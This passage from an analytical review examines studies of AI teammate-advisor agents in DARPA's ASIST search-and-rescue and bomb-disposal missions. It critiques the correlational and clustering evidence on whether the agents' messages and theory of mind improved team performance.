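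Regression to the mean would also predict improvement after the best-practices reminder, but the opposite happened. The definitions of the two conditions may explain part of the contrast. The "report drop" condition holds only while a player has answered none of a teammate's requests, so a single answer ends it. Unmet requests can pile up throughout a mission, and a player with five waiting can easily have more later. Pynadath and colleagues suggest instead that the reminder was irrelevant to what the teams were trying to do. The number of times a player had five or more requests waiting barely correlated with the final score, while the "report drop" condition correlated noticeably.

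The cheerleading result has a similar problem. In every mission, teams completed activities more often after the congratulation than before it, which the researchers took as a sign of a positive effect. But the agent could not congratulate anyone until a player had moved a victim to a triage area. If it sent the message after one of the first such moves, few rescues could have been completed beforehand.

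The researchers could have used the no-advisor teams to test all three messages by finding when each of those teams met the same condition and checking what happened next without a message. Pynadath and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Bendell and colleagues looked for correlations between the mix of messages a team received and its results. They analyzed each agent's teams separately and used only the second missions. Information and strategy messages were mostly associated with better results, and motivational messages with worse ones. Among teams advised by the Charles River Analytics agent, for instance, the correlation with mission score was 0.54 for information sharing and −0.56 for motivation. They described the analysis as exploratory and warned that their liberal threshold for significance could produce false positives.

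It is hard to infer cause from these correlations. For example, teams that received a larger share of marker reminders from the USC agent placed fewer markers (r = −0.60), and Bendell and colleagues wrote that the reminders led to less use. But the reminder was probably the agent's "reflection" message, which it could send only if a player had been stuck in a trap during the first mission. Teams that rarely mark dangerous rooms are more likely to walk into traps, so their poor marking may have caused the reminder.

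### Study 4: bomb disposal

Recruiting three people for the same session had slowed Study 3. Dragon avoided this delay by running sessions automatically and in parallel. Study 4 produced 1,160 missions by Arizona State's count, which does not include the recordings from Studies 2 and 3.

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), a study by University of Central Florida researchers, describes the task, in which three players began with three minutes of reconnaissance and had ten minutes in the field to find and defuse bombs. At any point they could vote to go to a shop, where the clock stopped and they could buy tools, study a shared map and plan for as long as they liked. They could type freely to each other only in the shop. In the field they communicated through map markers and beacons with preset messages, such as a call for help or a warning about fire.

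The bombs forced players to cooperate. Defusing a bomb took one to three steps, each of which used up a red, green or blue tool. A player could carry only two colors at a time, and the first step started a 15-second countdown. A player with red and blue tools could not finish a red-green-blue bomb unless a teammate with a green tool was close by. The team could arrange this in the shop if its members had recorded what they found. Some bombs were linked and exploded if players defused them in the wrong order.

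Two agents, RITA (DOLL and MIT) and ATLAS (Carnegie Mellon), advised the teams. They pointed out gaps in what teammates knew, commented on the team's activities and suggested ways for teammates to back one another up. By design, they had no information about parts of the environment the players had not yet encountered, and they did not tell players where to go.

The published analysis covers what players thought of their team and advisor in 1,095 completed missions. The researchers classified teams by their potential for the task, based on gaming experience and sense of direction, and by their potential for teamwork, based on measures of social skill and attitudes to group work. Teams with more of either kind of potential rated their advisor more favorably. Teams with higher scores also rated themselves more favorably, but the score had no significant influence on their ratings of the advisor.

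Players apparently did not credit the advisor for a good mission or blame it for a bad one, even though the survey included an item on whether its recommendations had improved the score. The ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the advisor's effect. DARPA had made users' trust one of its targets, but a team of sociable, experienced players might report trusting an advisor that did not help them.

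There appears to be no published estimate of how much RITA or ATLAS changed a team's score. An estimate would have to separate the effect of advice from that of practice, because only 276 people filled the roughly 3,300 player places in those missions. One of them played 131 times, while many played only once.

Adam Fouse of Aptima, which evaluated the agents, told Arizona State University in 2024 that their ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited", and that AI as a real-time member of a team was still in the future. He was describing agents designed in the early 2020s, and a current language model might perform differently as an advisor in the same missions.

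## Later analyses of the recorded teams

The evaluators released the recordings, surveys and agent messages, so researchers could use data from the same teams to study questions the experiments were not designed to answer. They could look for kinds of advice that were associated with high scores, traits that predicted which teams would do well, and early signs of trouble that a future advisor might use.

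These analyses can reveal patterns and suggest hypotheses, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. The evaluators varied only which advisor a team had, and each agent chose its messages in response to the team it was watching. A kind of message can therefore be associated with low scores because it harms teams, because agents send it to teams already in trouble, or because the agent that sends it most often happened to be assigned weaker teams.

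### What the advisors said

*The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of Central Florida group coded the Study 3 messages. The group removed exact duplicates, and three members then agreed on 14 categories. They gave each message a primary code and sometimes a secondary one. They settled differences by discussion, so the paper gives no rate of agreement between independent coders.

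The category "explicit theory of mind" covers messages that tell a player what someone seems to need, think or intend. In a companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) examine three other categories. Both papers pool data from the six agents and use only each team's second mission.

| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation between its share in a mission and the score |
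|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status update | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Explicit theory of mind | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Motivation | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Neither paper states the number of missions, but the p-values are consistent with a sample of about 90. The correlations are modest. The largest is 0.32, so the share of information messages accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in scores.

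The results for motivation and information are also partly the same finding, because shares within a mission add up to 100 percent. A larger share for motivation leaves less for everything else. In one mission an agent sent the same generic encouragement 38 times in 15 minutes. The correlation doesn't establish that this annoyed people, though it plausibly did.

Some of the messages that seemed helpful could only go to teams that were already doing well. One told players that five stabilized victims were waiting for transport, which an agent could send only after the medic had stabilized that many. Part of the positive correlation may therefore exist because good performance triggered the messages.

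The number of theory-of-mind messages in a mission correlated negatively with the score (r = −0.29), but their share of the mission's messages barely correlated with it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the messages may have told players things they already knew, or interfered with the players' own sense of what their teammates were doing. However, struggling teams would receive more of these messages even if the messages did no harm, because an agent tells Blue that he seems to need help with a critical victim when he is struggling with one.

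The category is also based on how the advice was worded rather than how the agent arrived at it. An agent might infer that Green's teammates don't know about a victim and tell Green to mention the marker, which the coders would classify under markers. Another might say "it seems you need help" by following a simple rule. The correlation is therefore poor evidence on whether theory of mind improved the advice.

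The agent-by-agent analysis by Bendell and colleagues found more favorable results for theory of mind. Among teams with the Charles River Analytics agent, those with a larger share of theory-of-mind messages tended to place more markers (r = 0.60). Among teams with SIFT's agent, they tended to remove more markers (r = 0.71), which keeps the shared map up to date. Both results are exploratory, and each is based on about 14 teams.

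### Which teams might benefit from advice

A team's traits before the mission are a safer starting point because no advisor could have affected them. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, rated each Study 3 player's taskwork and teamwork potential. The scales are those described for Study 4, except that taskwork also included a timed test of game skills. They rated a player high on a scale if the player scored above the median on at least two of its three measures, and gave each team the rating that most of its members had.

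The researchers then compared 53 teams that were either high on both scales or low on both, and grouped the six AI agents as one type of advisor. They measured effects by eta squared, the proportion of the variation in an outcome that is associated with a given factor. As a rule of thumb, they considered values under 0.06 small and values over 0.14 large.

The kind of advisor had no significant effect on the score overall (eta squared 0.03), but its effect depended on the team's profile (eta squared 0.14, p = 0.019). Low-potential teams scored higher with an AI advisor than with none, and the gain was about the same with a human advisor. High-potential teams may have scored slightly worse with an AI advisor. The paper's abstract describes the result for low-potential teams as a strong positive impact.

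That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because only 15 of the 113 teams had no advisor. If about half of these fell into the two extreme groups, as in the sample as a whole, each group had about four unadvised teams, and one or two unusually bad teams could produce the interaction. Bendell and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say it is unclear whether the advisors caused the worse performance of some advised teams.

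A second result from the same 53 teams is more directly relevant to advice. Teams without an advisor lost more time to rooms that trapped players, and the kind of advisor accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in time lost (p = 0.005). Only the engineer knew which rooms were dangerous, so this measure depends on whether that knowledge reached the other players. The comparison group is the same small one, but this time the average difference favors having an advisor.

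The bomb-disposal missions of Study 4 suggest the opposite about which teams benefit. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* reports that high-potential teams seemed to gain most, particularly from suggestions about dividing the work, though it does not include a full analysis of performance. It found no clear overall benefit compared with what might be expected of human-only teams. The two findings about who benefits can both be true because the agents and the task had changed, but together they give designers little guidance on which teams to help.

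Players' opinions of the advisor show a similar mismatch. In Study 3, teams with low taskwork but high teamwork potential found the AI advice most reasonable. In Study 4, teams high on both scales gave the best ratings. The effects in Study 4 are real but small:

| What players rated in Study 4 | Teamwork potential (eta squared) | Taskwork potential (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| How well the team worked together | 0.050 | 0.026 |
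| Comfort in depending on the advisor | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| Whether the advisor improved coordination | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Whether the advisor improved the score | 0.011 | 0.018 |

Even these figures are less certain than they look, because the analysis treats each mission as a separate observation although some people played dozens of times. It could therefore count one player's high opinion of the advisor many times.

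### Predicting performance from conversation

*TRIBE* analyzes only what players said to one another in Study 3, not their actions. It uses 222 transcripts, one for each mission, ranging from 80 to 370 lines. The researchers first applied a topic model, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same transcripts, without using word order or meaning. One topic might have many words about rubble, and another many about injuries. The model found 12 topics, and the researchers described each transcript by the proportion of each topic in it.

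A second program sorted the transcripts into eight clusters with similar proportions. The clusters' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. A mission's cluster accounts for 18.5 percent of the variation in scores, or 25.4 percent after the researchers tried other methods. When they shuffled the scores at random 1,000 times, the second figure never rose above 15.2 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the link between talk and score.

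Practice probably explains some of that link. Second missions make up 71 to 89 percent of the four best clusters but only 9 to 16 percent of the next three. Teams talk differently and score higher on their second mission, so a cluster can reflect that change rather than how good the team is. The worst cluster is the most promising warning sign because it has nearly equal numbers of first and second missions.

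Given the first tenth of a transcript, the method picked the right cluster 47 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for always guessing the most common one. Accuracy rose to 76 percent with three tenths of the transcript and 90 percent with half. The first tenth falls roughly within the two minutes of planning, so an advisor could in principle act before the search began.

However, the method predicts a whole transcript's cluster from part of that same transcript, so by the halfway point it is already using half the words that determine the answer. The researchers also built the topics and clusters from the same 222 transcripts, so the figures do not show how well the method would work on new teams. Even a correct cluster leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. Within the best cluster, scores had a standard deviation of 131 points.

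The method did better on Study 4, where clusters accounted for 44.3 percent of the variation. *TRIBE* attributes this to the unlimited planning time in the shop, which gave teams more opportunity to show how they worked. Another explanation is that the 231 missions came from only 30 teams. A team that plays eight times will tend to reuse its phrases and score at its usual level, so a cluster may partly reflect which team was playing.

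Ustun, Jorvekar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Routing Decisions of Search and Rescue Teams*, propose a different warning sign. The agent compares the routes players choose with near-optimal routes that a neural network generates quickly, and a large gap could mean the agent should step in. But the player might have information the network lacks, or be walking over to help a teammate, so the agent would still have to work out why the player took the longer way.

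*TRIBE* also used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the clusters by behavior and performance. The model labeled the worst cluster "Good Communication". It produced sensible labels only after the researchers gave it the ranking, and even then it named the fourth cluster "Rank-4 Team". The researchers say that frontier models might do better. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they could infer from the same conversations.

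### Were the unadvised teams stronger?

*TRIBE* also compares the advisors. The researchers cut each transcript into tenths, assigned each tenth to a cluster, and counted how often teams moved from one cluster to another. For each of the six agents, the advised teams' pattern of moves differed significantly from that of unadvised teams. For the human advisor, it did not (p = 0.31). The researchers conclude that the agents changed how teams communicated, while the human advisor fitted in with what teams would have done anyway.

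The test's p-values are unreliable because each condition has about 250 moves spread over 64 possible combinations, or about four per combination, and because successive moves by one team are not independent. The result also doesn't show whether an agent changed a team or the team was already different.

*TRIBE* argues that the teams differed. It groups the clusters into three tiers and finds that unadvised teams had the most missions in the top tier and the fewest in the bottom one.

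| Advisor | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | Net moves to a better cluster after a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 7 | 5 | |
| Charles River Analytics | 15 | 2 | 11 | −0.4% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 13 | 8 | 7 | −1.8% |
| DOLL and MIT | 12 | 6 | 10 | −1.7% |
| SIFT | 12 | 5 | 11 | −1.9% |
| Arizona | 11 | 7 | 10 | −1.4% |
| USC | 9 | 6 | 13 | 12.5% |
| Human | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5.5% |

The table cannot support *TRIBE*'s conclusion that the strong results without an advisor came from the makeup of the teams rather than the absence of advice. The clusters describe conversations that took place while the advisors were active. If an agent made its team talk less productively, the team would land in a lower tier and look like a weak team. *TRIBE* itself argues that all six agents changed how teams talk, so the tiers can't measure what the teams were like beforehand.

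The counts across all eight conditions vary about as much as expected by chance (chi-square 13.5 with 14 degrees of freedom, p about 0.5), so the table gives no evidence of a flaw in how the evaluators assigned teams. The counts are also consistent with teams of equal quality and advisors that made no difference.

Better evidence comes from before the advisors had much opportunity to act, such as the weaker skill-test scores that Pynadath and colleagues reported for USC's teams. In *TRIBE*, unadvised teams had a 77 percent chance of talking like one of the three best clusters at the start of a mission, compared with 58 to 67 percent for the others. Half of those starts belong to second missions, when advised teams had already played one mission with their advisor, so first missions alone would make a cleaner test. USC's teams were probably weaker than average. It is plausible that the unadvised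 teams were unusually strong, but this is less well supported.

The USC agent's apparent advantage in the last column of the table could be due to chance or to teams starting in low clusters. After the agent's 80 messages, teams moved to a better cluster 26 times and to a worse one 16 times. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. Teams that start in low clusters also have more room to rise than to fall, and USC had the most missions in the bottom tier.

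Two of *TRIBE*'s authors, Nikolos Gurney and David Pynadath, helped build the USC agent. *TRIBE* attributes the low standing of that agent's teams to the teams themselves and ranks the agent's messages as the most beneficial. Since the data are public, other researchers can check both claims, ideally starting with the pre-mission surveys and skill tests.

### How much the task needed theory of mind

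In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) offers a more basic reason why the agents made so little difference. He argues that players could excel at the ASIST tasks without rich social interaction, which left the agents' theory of mind largely redundant. He considers ASIST the most systematic attempt so far to put such agents into realistic teams, but he criticizes researchers for studying how a machine should reason about minds while neglecting when it is worth the effort. He cites negotiation research in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simple ones.

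Study 2 is the obvious objection, because the evaluators gave one player a reversed marker legend to create false beliefs. In Gurney's own model, theory of mind is useful when people have different information, and the reversed legend created that difference.

Gurney has a good case, though, on whether theory of mind helps a team. A false belief matters to an advisor only if it hurts the team and the players don't correct it themselves. In Study 2, the program tested agents on planted false beliefs, but the players often corrected these themselves, and the agents could only watch. Agents could tell players about such mistakes in Study 3, but the program had apparently removed that particular problem by then, since Williams and colleagues list a single set of marker meanings for every player.

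Study 3 did keep other differences in what players knew. The clearest was the engineer's information about dangerous rooms, and the time unadvised teams lost to traps suggests that players did not always pass it on. If those teams were also stronger than average, as *TRIBE* argues, their losses are more notable. This fits Gurney's view that the agents still made valuable contributions. But it doesn't show that theory of mind produced those contributions, since a routine reminder to mark dangerous rooms might have worked just as well. Study 3 compared six agents that differed in almost every respect. To find out what theory of mind added, the evaluators would have needed to run the same agent with and without its model of what players believed.
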